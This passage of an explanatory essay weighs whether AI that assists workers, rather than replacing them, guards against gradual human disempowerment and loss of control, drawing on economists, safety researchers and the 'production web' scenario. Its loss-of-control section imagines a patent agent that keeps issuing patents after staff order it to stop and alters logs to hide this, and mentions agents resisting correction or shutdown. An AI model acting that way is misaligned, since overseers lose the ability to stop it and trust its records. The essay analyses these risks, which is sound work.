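# Does AI that assists people, rather than replacing them, reduce gradual disempowerment and loss of control?

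## What augmentation is, and what the two risks are

In the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), augmentation means that AI helps a person do a task better, or do a new one, while the person still does the work. Automation means that AI takes over a task that a person did before. Economists have long debated whether firms should pursue augmentation or automation, mostly out of concern about wages and inequality. One of them, Erik Brynjolfsson, used the term "Turing Trap" for the danger that people will lose bargaining power to machines that imitate them. The same choice bears on two larger risks. One is gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

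AI can either assist or replace people in the same job. A patent examiner, for example, reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art") and decides whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious. *PatRe* (2026), which tests how well language models write patent examination documents, treats this work as an exchange. The examiner sends a formal report (the "office action") that weighs the applicant's claims against the prior art, and the applicant argues back.

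In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) describe how the United States Patent and Trademark Office began adding AI to its examiners' search software in 2021. Examiners used to search by keyword and field, and might spend a full day sifting thousands of documents for one application. With a new tool called More Like This, they can mark a document as relevant and find others that share its concepts, even if the wording differs. They can also give the novel part of an invention more weight in the search than standard industry terms. Queries that took hours now take seconds, and by June 2024 almost 80% of examiners had used at least one AI search feature. The tool augments the job as a whole, because the examiner still reads, judges and writes. But it has also automated much of the sifting, so whether it counts as augmentation or automation depends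 on how finely one divides the work into tasks.

An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on about a thousand realistic patent examination tasks, with a library of over a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers. The agent writes its own queries, opens documents, searches again based on what it finds, and drafts the office action. *PatentAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on eight kinds of patent work, including the applicant's tasks of drafting applications and replying to office actions. Both are research benchmarks, and no patent office runs on them. But if agents handled both sides, the whole correspondence could take place without a person.

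Two arrangements fall between the search tool and the agent working alone. With a human in the loop, a person must decide or approve before the system acts. For example, the agent drafts the office action, and an examiner has to sign it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Here the agent sends out office actions all day, and an examiner follows them on a screen and recalls the ones that look wrong. Neither arrangement is the same as augmentation. An examiner who signs finished drafts is in the loop, but the agent has taken over the searching, comparing and writing that made up most of her job. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reports that some researchers fear people will end up in this position, as thoughtless "approvers".

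Economists often use the word more narrowly. Acemoglu and colleagues reserve "labor-augmenting" for technology that makes workers more effective at tasks they already do, such as an electric cable stripper that replaces a hand tool. Such technology doesn't change which tasks people and machines do, so it barely changes the labour share, the part of national income that people earn from work. Wages may rise or fall, depending on how far prices drop as output grows. A robot that installs the cable is automation. It raises output per hour, but the electrician's expertise loses value and labour's share of that activity falls. Fibre-optic networks made new expertise valuable because they created work that nobody had done before. This is new task creation, the only category the three economists class as unambiguously good for workers. They are tentative about the examiners' search tool because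 it may or may not create such work. If it lets examiners make deeper comparisons with the prior art than anyone could before, their expertise gains value, but if it only speeds up the old work, it may simply save labour.

### The gradual-disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes how humanity might lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. Its six-claim argument starts from the present, in which economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, though not completely and not always justly. This fit between what they produce and what people want is not automatic. The paper calls it "alignment", a term AI researchers more often use for the fit between an AI system and its designers' intentions.

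The second claim is that people keep institutions aligned with their interests in two ways. They steer them explicitly, by voting, buying, boycotting and striking, and implicitly, because institutions need human work and thought to run. The implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas supply it, mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can pay for it because she too does work that somebody needs. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of national output, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century, so most of the economy depends on people as both workers and consumers. States have depended on their citizens for taxes, administration and soldiers, and the need for educated workers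 and willing armies pushed governments toward public schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictatorship has to staff its security forces with people, who can refuse an order. Culture also depends on people, because ideas spread through them, and ideas that ruin the people who hold them have tended to disappear with them.

The third claim is that if AI does the work, both kinds of steering weaken together. A strike has force only while the employer needs the strikers. A boycott needs customers with money, and most people's money comes from wages. People can still vote, but a government that lives on taxes from AI profits and uses machines for policing loses less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation with that of oil states. The process can also begin before AI is able to do the work. Where people expect AI to take over an occupation, firms and students have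 less reason to invest in the skills it requires, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes switching to AI more attractive.

Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people. The fourth claim is that AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do. Recommendation algorithms have made online content more addictive by testing different versions against each other. More capable systems could search through far more stories, images and arguments for whatever holds attention, and do so faster than societies learn to recognise the harm.

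The fifth claim is that the three systems can make each other worse as easily as they can keep each other in check, as when the state regulates the market or culture restrains the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to win favourable policy and favourable attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue, so it gains leverage over them just as they lose leverage over it. The pressure to adopt AI is also widespread, because firms and states that keep people in charge fear losing to those that do not.

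The sixth claim is that if the three systems drift far enough, and drift together, people end up unable "to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe because, at the extreme, people might not be able to secure even their own survival.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may grow richer through capital they own or payments from the state, but their share of influence shrinks. Growing prosperity hides the shift. Elections continue, but politicians turn to AI systems for advice on what laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. As a cultural example, they point to many Indigenous peoples of North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely than before, but whose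 cultures are marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by every usual measure. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop supplying resource-intensive goods that only people want. Some things, especially entertainment, could stay cheap. Citizens might be unable to follow the law without a machine to interpret it. Kulveit and colleagues think even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources to ends of its own choosing.

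People would presumably object long before that point if they saw it happening, and in the economy and the state they might see it. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper on culture, argues that cultural loss is harder to notice because culture forms the preferences people would use to judge it. A worker knows when she has lost her job, but someone whose tastes and convictions have shifted under the influence of AI-made culture notices only that she wants different things. Public consultations, boycotts and elections all rely on people feeling that something is wrong.

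The argument depends on several conditions. AI must keep improving until it can compete with people at nearly everything, though no sudden leap is needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that such accounts all assume uninterrupted progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing over work does not by itself amount to disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains. A patent office that has handed its work to AI agents, for example, can return to human examiners as long as some people still know how to examine a patent.

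### Loss of control

Researchers have not settled on one definition of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares several and finds that they cover similar ground but are worded too differently to yield a common definition, with some referring to control over AI systems and others to oversight of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Both descriptions concern people's control over particular AI systems.

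According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a scenario requires a system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. The choice between augmentation and automation most directly affects opportunity. For example, an agent that examines patent applications by itself must have some authority to grant patents and access to the patent office's computers, whereas a search tool that returns documents to an examiner has no such authority.

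The patent office also shows how the two risks differ. Loss of control would mean, for instance, that an agent keeps issuing patents after the staff have ordered it to stop, and alters the logs to hide this from them. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every agent examined every application exactly as instructed. The applicants could themselves be mostly automated firms, and patents could eventually stop serving inventors or the public in any way that people chose, with nobody on the staff able to read a claim well enough to object. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that society can drift away from human interests while each AI system meets the goal its operator gave it. Making individual systems obey their designers would therefore do much to prevent loss of control, but it would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. Nor would preventing disempowerment be enough to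 prevent loss of control, since an AI system could escape its operators even in an economy where everyone has a job.

Some writers define loss of control more broadly. In a footnote, the safety report distinguishes "active" loss of control, which is its subject, from a "passive" form, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. The passive form is close to gradual disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a society can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and the scenarios Kulveit and colleagues describe would largely count as loss of control. Chin and colleagues still distinguish losing control of AI systems from losing the ability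 to shape the world, and they observe that people often assume the first leads to the second without explaining how. Most of the disagreement over augmentation depends on that distinction, so the narrow sense of loss of control is more useful here.

### What augmentation might preserve

Keeping people in the work could help against these dangers by preserving their economic leverage, which is the power to withhold work that others need. Implicit alignment depends on that need for human work. Keeping people involved could also preserve oversight of AI, because people who work alongside a system are in a position to see what it does and stop it. And it could preserve people's skill and judgment. Without these, they have little to bargain with and cannot tell good output from bad.

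Arguments for augmentation often treat these as one benefit, but a person can keep one and lose another. A small staff might be able to shut down systems that do nearly all of a country's work, which would keep oversight intact but leave the rest of the population with no leverage. Electricians who keep a data centre running could halt it by striking and still know nothing about what the AI systems inside it are doing. People can also lose skill while keeping their jobs and authority. The safety report cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. That is one study of one task, but it examined a very ordinary kind of augmentation.

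A person's presence does not guarantee that people direct the work either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers human-AI teams whose output departs systematically from the values that people working alone would have expressed. If such teams outcompete unaided people because they are faster or more capable, economically and culturally important work could move away from human values even though every team includes a person.

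Kulveit and colleagues leave this question unresolved. One of their research priorities is to distinguish beneficial augmentation of human capabilities from "problematic displacement of human influence", and they propose measurements that might help, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. There is no agreed method even for the simpler job of sorting everyday uses of AI into augmentation and automation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) counts conversations as augmentation when the user checks work, refines it with the AI or learns from it, and as automation when the user hands over the task outright or only passes results back in a "feedback loop". *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), which analyses 3,364 patterns of use from the AI company Anthropic's Economic Index, counts feedback loops as augmentation, on the grounds that people are refining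 the output, and reports 78.7% augmentation and 21.3% automation. Feedback loops make up 32.5% of its total, so counting them as automation would change the result to 46.2% augmentation and 53.8% automation.

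## The view that augmentation protects people's power and control

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that AI researchers have tried to imitate people ever since, and that too much imitation harms the people imitated. The paper distinguishes machines that complement human labour from those that substitute for it. A bulldozer is a complement, because an employer will pay far more for a worker who can drive one than for a worker with a shovel. Brynjolfsson claims that if AI lets people do things they could never do before, production still needs them, so they can insist on a share of the proceeds and keep their bargaining power in labour markets and political decisions. If AI copies what they already do, he argues, its owner can manage without them and they lose that power.

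Brynjolfsson explains this partly by where knowledge is held. Running even a medium-sized business takes more knowledge than one person can hold, so firms have had to spread it across many people. A firm also can't buy that knowledge outright. A patent office, for example, can hire an examiner with twenty years' experience in battery chemistry, but it can't own what she knows. Brynjolfsson draws on incomplete contracts theory, which studies bargaining when no contract can cover every eventuality. Under that theory, whoever controls an asset that others cannot do without has the stronger position. The examiner's knowledge is such an asset, so she can ask for better pay and a voice in decisions. Once the office has put her knowledge into software, it can copy, sell or pool that knowledge, and her power passes to whoever owns the software.

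An alternative is to automate everything and share the gains. Brynjolfsson grants that this is possible in principle, but argues that people no longer needed for production would be in a weak position if those who controlled the technology later changed the shares. He cites free trade as a precedent. Economists recommended opening markets and compensating the workers and regions that lost out, but the winners gained power and reneged on the compensation. The "trap" is an equilibrium in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

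Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation creates more wealth, so people would not have to give up prosperity to keep their influence. He imagines that inventors had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but nothing close to modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since then came from goods and services that did not yet exist. Median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, which he attributes mostly to technology amplifying workers, though he warns that this pattern may not continue. A 2018 study he co-wrote gives weaker support. It found no occupation among 950 in which machine learning could do every task, but it assessed the machine learning of 2018 and is little evidence about current systems.

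Brynjolfsson argues that firms don't already prefer augmentation, despite its value, because three groups have incentives to favor automation. Researchers find it easier to copy an existing human skill than to invent a useful new one. Managers see wages as their largest cost. Legislators tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top federal rate in the United States was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He wants to correct these incentives without slowing the technology.

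A good deal of economic theory supports the claim about pay. For the claim about politics, Brynjolfsson relies on the general observation that concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power. He doesn't explain how workers gain a say over laws when their employers can't replace them.

### Buying time

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the argument from inequality to disempowerment. Their title alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of states that get their income from oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. They argue that if AI supplies the labour, governments and companies lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, which could disempower most of humanity, gradually or suddenly.

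Drago and Laine expect large firms to replace their employees layer by layer, starting with the most junior. Companies that bought laptops in the 2000s still needed analysts to use them, but a company with an AI system that does an analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year does not need the analyst. In their account, the company first stops hiring junior staff, then lays them off, and does the same to their managers as the systems improve. Firms that hold back lose out to competitors. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement" and describe its last stage, in which some firms have no human employees, as the most speculative.

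Their remedy has three parts: prevent AI catastrophes, spread AI widely, and strengthen democratic institutions. Augmentation is part of spreading AI widely, which has two stages. In the first stage, developers build AI that keeps people involved in producing value, and try to make this stage last as long as possible. In the second, AI outcompetes people at most work, and people keep a role by owning and directing the AI systems that do it.

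The first stage is valuable mainly because it gives people time to act. Political change is slow, so a society that notices full automation and goes through it within one election cycle has little chance to respond. Drago and Laine compare the danger to Russia's economic "shock therapy", in which a few oligarchs rapidly took over the country's resources. While firms and states still need people, they have a reason to look after them even where no law requires it. People can also use this time to earn money, start businesses and build up their own data and expertise, so that the gains from AI do not all go to a handful of AI companies.

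*The Intelligence Curse* proposes dividing up agency to lengthen this period. An agent has goals, awareness of its situation, plans, a way of implementing them, and actions. Developers usually try to put all of these into one system, but they could build systems that supply only some and leave the rest to people. In a patent office, for instance, AI might plan and run the search while the examiner decides what to look for and what to do with the results. Drago and Laine also want interfaces that let people direct AI quickly, models that a small business can adapt to its own knowledge, and cheap AI. A company replacing an employee can afford a system that costs $20,000 a year, but most individuals who might use it to compete with that company can't.

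Drago and Laine concede that there are reasons to think agents are the most competitive design in the long run and that divided designs are "eventually uncompetitive". In April 2025 they expected the period of useful human involvement to last at least a few years, partly because AI was then especially bad at long tasks. They don't offer augmentation as a permanent fix, but they object to considering only permanent ones, because a society that is still free and democratic when that period ends will know more than people do now and may have very capable AI to help it.

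In the second stage, each person would have AI agents aligned in detail to her values, judgment and local knowledge. The agents would earn her an income, which the state would tax as hers. Drago and Laine would forbid AI systems to own assets or shares, sit on boards or serve as senior executives, so that people remain at the top of every firm. They also suggest that governments prepare to distribute part of the income of highly automated companies, perhaps through a public wealth fund.

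By then, though, the protection comes mostly from property and law. An owner whose agents do the work cannot go on strike, and unless her judgment still adds something, she depends on the state to respect her property rights. This is close to the weakness Brynjolfsson saw in redistribution. Drago and Laine answer that ownership will be widespread and democratic institutions stronger by then. Their proposal therefore depends on what people do during the first stage. If a few companies still own nearly everything when that stage ends, augmentation will only have postponed the problem.

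They also worry that augmentation could favour the most talented, because AI helps people most at the frontier of a field, where AI's own abilities are still patchy. They argue that even if only a small fraction of people remained economically relevant, states and companies would have a reason to invest in the population to find them. That may be a good reason to run schools, but it is a much weaker reason to listen to adults who turn out not to be exceptional.

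### Which technologies make people more valuable

Drago and Laine regard tools such as hammers and computers as usually complementary to labour. Acemoglu and colleagues apply a stricter test by asking whether a technology makes human expertise more valuable. Expertise commands a high price only if a valuable activity requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship. This complicates Brynjolfsson's idea of indispensability, because even if a crossing needs a guard, each individual guard is easy to replace and so has little bargaining power.

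Acemoglu and colleagues use the two conditions to sort technologies into five kinds.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster model replaces that electric stripper | May rise or fall | Little change |
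| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | May rise or fall |
| New task creation | Fibre-optic networks require new kinds of installation work | Rises | Rises |

Capital-augmenting technology, like the labour-augmenting kind, has an uncertain effect on pay, because both only speed up existing work. Expertise-levelling technology helps one group of workers at another's expense. Before the oximeter, measuring blood oxygen took one person to draw the blood, another to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Now a technician can do the whole job with a small device. The technician gains, but the others' skills become less scarce and so less valuable, unless they can move on to harder cases.

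Acemoglu and colleagues say that only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, because no existing worker loses a market to it and the new expertise is scarce. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But the new work has to demand new skills. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. These jobs were quick to learn and paid little, and automation now threatens many of them.

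How AI that assists workers affects them depends a lot on its design. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with three imagined tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives instructions through a hard hat fitted with cameras and sensors, so that an untrained person with a screwdriver can service a plane. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but also helps beginners catch up with veterans. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no workforce. All three keep a person in production, but with the first, airlines no longer have a reason to pay for certified skill, and wages fall. Only the third is unambiguously good for workers. Keeping humans in the loop of value production, as Drago and Laine propose, would therefore protect workers' bargaining position only if the work still required scarce skills.

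Sometimes the same software can either assist workers or control them. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for low-wage workers, advises cleaners on which product will remove a stain and checks that they have finished the job. Amazon uses a phone app to monitor and dismiss its Flex delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little in their technology and mainly in the employer's intention. They say they cannot predict which model will prevail.

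Employers' choices about what to automate lend some support to the idea that expertise gives workers leverage. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms direct automation toward tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. A firm may do this even if it reduces total output, because shareholders and managers keep a larger share of it. Firms in conflict with a union may also automate to weaken its bargaining position. Managers would have less reason to pay for making workers replaceable if workers gained nothing from being hard to replace. But the same incentives may lead firms to avoid the tools that would help workers most, and the three economists propose nine policy directions to change those incentives.

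They also have a technical reason to expect collaboration to work. An automated system has to be almost flawless, since nobody is there to catch its errors. A tool for experts, such as a stethoscope, can be useful even if it is far from flawless. This argument is strongest where AI makes mistakes that a person can recognise, and it weakens as systems become reliable enough to work alone. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AI able to exceed all human capabilities is close.

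### Designing AI for collaboration

Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, ask what engineers would have to build if their goal were collaboration. They don't object to automation itself, but think too much research aims to automate all human labour. Most current agents are designed for delegation, where a person assigns a task, leaves, and checks the result later. Many systems with a "human in the loop" also involve the person only at the start and the end.

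One of their proposals is the "white box" agent, which shows its sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate work. A patent examiner using one could see that the agent had dismissed an earlier invention because of an unfamiliar technical term, and correct the mistake before the agent drafted the report. Such agents are hard to train because most available data records only finished work. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings may learn to produce a similar picture, but its training data includes none of the sketches and revisions that led to them. Software is an exception because programmers have published detailed histories of their work. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without those public records, in which coding agents produce only compiled programs, which machines can run but people can hardly read. Programmers could no longer follow or amend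 the work, and the agents would replace them instead of amplifying their abilities.

Extending the method to law or medicine requires recording how lawyers and doctors reach their results. Unger and Narayanan note that companies are already collecting such records, often to build agents that replace the people recorded. For Brynjolfsson, the knowledge in people's heads keeps economic power dispersed, and these records transfer that knowledge to whoever holds the data. A white-box agent could therefore help an individual lawyer direct her work while making lawyers in general easier to replace. Who owns the records and how the owners may use them matter as much as how legible the agent is.

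Unger and Narayanan's second proposal is to make agents faster. Users now choose between chatbots that answer quickly but superficially and agents that work thoroughly but slowly. Unger and Narayanan observe that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, the conversation would become delegation. Long waits also break "flow", the absorbed state in which people lose track of time and fatigue. Many programmers report that supervising coding agents has taken them out of flow and left them overloaded or burnt out. Unger and Narayanan hypothesize that faster agents could restore it.

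They also want people to be able to steer an agent continually while it works, without taking turns with it. Coding agents already allow a primitive form of this. The patent examiner could then redirect a search as documents appeared, much as she might with a human assistant beside her.

Unger and Narayanan call these directions tentative and experimental, so the agenda identifies problems to solve but does not yet show that collaborative agents can compete with autonomous ones. Narayanan is optimistic that people will have a role. In a keynote published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that AI will greatly amplify human potential and that people should build skills that complement it, along with taste and judgment. He described the goal as human and AI "co-superintelligence". He acknowledged that his framework might stop applying after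 a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

### Tools instead of agents

AI safety researchers have a separate reason to prefer tools. An agent that pursues a goal over many steps may resist being corrected or switched off, because either could keep it from reaching the goal. A tool that answers a question and stops needs less access to other systems, and if it has no goals of its own, it has no reason to resist correction.

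The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a design of this kind in 2025, called "Scientist AI". It would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with an estimate of its own uncertainty, but it would not act in the world. They suggest that it could speed up research and serve as a guardrail by judging whether another agent's proposed action is too dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human*, also from 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He recommends powerful tools that do not combine all three.

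Someone can still turn a question-answering system into part of an agent just by writing a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer. So the protection also depends on what people are allowed to connect the system to, and on whether they can resist letting it act when that would give them an advantage.

Tools of this sort need not preserve many jobs. If a non-agentic system answered every question about prior art, one examiner might do the work of fifty, and the other forty-nine would have no leverage. *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a related ideal of technology that gives people greater control over "ever-increasing automation". On that view, automation can keep growing as long as people direct it, but the economic argument holds only if many people still do work that others need.

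Drago and Laine come closest to combining the two arguments. They favour tools over unitary agents mainly to keep people economically relevant, but they add that spreading AI widely would make it harder for a rogue system to take over, because the rest of the world would be better able to resist. They say this holds if AI systems cannot improve themselves extremely fast. If one could, preventing any rogue system from arising would matter more than strengthening everyone else. To keep AI under control, they rely mostly on other measures, such as technical alignment research and stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

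Proponents of augmentation claim different benefits for it. Brynjolfsson claims that it protects people's leverage at work and in politics, and does not discuss AI systems that escape human direction. Drago and Laine also claim that it protects leverage, but only for a limited period. Bengio and Aguirre want to keep AI under human control, and their proposals could succeed even if most people lost their jobs. Unger and Narayanan defend their agenda on technical and economic grounds. An agent that people can understand and steer should be easier to oversee, but they argue for it because it would improve collaboration.

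Acemoglu and colleagues don't claim that augmentation protects people against either disempowerment or loss of control. They write about wages, expertise and labour's share of income, and come closest to disempowerment when they remark that concentrated wealth endangers democratic government. Their work can show which technologies are likely to keep human skill valuable. It would take a further argument to show that valuable skill gives people influence over the state, and another to show that this influence gives them control over AI.

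## The view that augmentation is a passing phase

Drago and Laine value augmentation mainly for the time it buys. Other writers doubt that it can buy much time, or that the time is worth having. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI working alone will come to do a job as well as AI and a person working together.
2. From then on, the person adds only cost and delay.
3. Firms and states that drop the person will beat those that keep one.
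4. Nobody can stop all of them from doing so.

If all four premises are true of a job, augmentation in that job ends, and the leverage, oversight and skill it preserved may be lost too. Rejecting this conclusion requires denying at least one premise. For example, a patent examiner might keep her job because she still catches errors that an agent misses, or because applicants accept a refusal more readily from a person. Offices that rely on agents alone might also grant so many bad patents that inventors stop trusting the offices, or the law might reserve the decision for a person.

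The premise about quality is stronger than the argument needs. An employer weighs the cost of mistakes against the cost of salaries. If the agent is much cheaper and its mistakes do the employer little harm, the employer may drop the person even while the pair still does better work than the agent alone. But in flying airliners, even a small difference in quality could keep people in the job for a long time. The phase would therefore end at different times in different occupations.

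### An interim of unknown length

The idea that partnership is temporary is about as old as the modern case for partnership. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) imagined people and computers depending on each other as closely as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider, a psychologist, had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He looked for information, converted other researchers' measurements into a comparable form and plotted graphs, and he saw the answer as soon as he had the graphs.

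Licklider called symbiosis between people and computers "probably not the ultimate paradigm". He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

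Licklider conceded the point to avoid a quarrel with AI enthusiasts. He did not argue for it or explain how the partnership would end. The signs of progress he cited included a program that proved geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and another that its inventors called the "general problem solver". Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, remarks that such programs must have felt like rapid progress at the time, though they do not in hindsight. The interim has lasted decades longer than the Air Force estimated. That is a good reason to distrust any predicted end date, but it does not show that the interim will last.

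Licklider also described the large computer-centred control systems of his day, whose designers had tried to automate everything and fallen short. The remaining operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He did not count this as symbiosis. A person can therefore still have a job after the partnership with the computer has ended. For example, an examiner who handles only the applications an agent can't process has less work each time an engineer fixes one of the agent's weaknesses.

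"Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, discusses the proposal to keep AI safe by letting it only give advice. The essay gives two reasons why users would drop the human partner. The first is economic. Users usually want the action itself, which a tool leaves to a person. For example, a trader has little use for excellent advice about a price that will last a few microseconds, because the price will have changed before she can read it.

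Gwern's other reason is that agents should become more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, and when to consult a database or run other software. It can also help improve its own design. Anyone who insisted on tools would then have a slower and less capable system. This argument directly challenges Bengio and Aguirre, who hope to get most of the benefits of intelligence without the autonomy.

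Large language models weaken the claim about intelligence. They acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text that people had written, without choosing what to read, so a system can become very capable before anyone makes it an agent. But developers have since turned these models into agents, largely for the economic reason. Scientific American reports that developers under pressure to show returns on multibillion-dollar investments are promoting agents as the next wave of consumer technology. It contrasts agents with chatbots, which need "constant hand-holding", the part of the work that augmentation leaves to people.

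### How competition removes the person

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, includes a fictional story that starts with augmentation. Software companies sell "management assistants" that study a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend better decisions. Managers find they can automate most of their own jobs by letting the software direct their staff. An engineering assistant follows, and it can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Most people are better off at first, because prices fall and many who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire. Some idealistic firms keep human workers, but they fail because they can't match their competitors' prices.

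The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, since an automated partner closes a deal faster. Firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and robotic manufacturing eventually supply everything the others need, so together they can run without human input. Critch and Russell call this a "production web". The firms pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human managers. People already depend on the firms for basic needs by the time they agree that the firms are doing harm. Farmland, drinking water and even oxygen begin to run out. In the best case, people shut the web down and live through decades of economic disruption.

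The story isn't evidence that any of this will happen, and it assumes that machines become able to do almost every job. Its main contribution is the idea that firms may prefer automated partners. In ordinary competition, a firm that keeps its human workers loses if its product is worse or more expensive. In the story, it can also lose suppliers and customers because it is slow to reply, so each firm that replaces its workers makes it harder for the others to keep theirs. Critch and Russell don't regard the outcome as inevitable. They call for regulators to act early and in coordination, and compare the task to food safety, where an agency can test for small amounts of lead that consumers can't detect.

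Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives that would also push firms toward replacing people. One is competitive pressure, which they expect to affect decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources as well as routine tasks. Firms that keep strict human oversight would then fall behind firms that give it up. Another is scale. An expert takes years to train and can't be copied, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer businesses that do not depend on people.

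A third incentive comes from gaps in regulation. Employing people involves minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while using AI systems involves few equivalent costs. The last incentive arises when investment in human skills falls because people expect automation.

Some of these incentives are easier to change than others. The advantage of scale follows from the nature of software, but the regulatory gap comes from laws that legislators could rewrite. As Brynjolfsson also complained, that gap may make a person look more expensive relative to AI than under a neutral tax system. Expecting AI to replace people can help make the premise about quality come true, by lowering the standard AI has to meet. If patent offices stop training examiners because they expect agents to replace them, in ten years the agents will be competing with less skilled examiners.

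The change may also be hard to reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI that starts with emails and administrative work, and later supervises whole departments and supply chains too vast for anyone to manage. Once AI sets the pace, firms need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off would take away their livelihoods. People take each step to save time or money, without intending to surrender authority. Armed forces face the same pressure, since a military without AI would be outmatched.

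Hendrycks and colleagues call this a loss of control, but it is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment, because it does not require any system to disobey anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues present the sequence as plausible and do not measure how far it has gone. If they are right about the order of events, the premise that nobody can stop the process becomes more accurate over time. Restraint would be easiest while augmentation is still common, but the reasons for restraint would also be least visible then.

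### Whether anyone could choose otherwise

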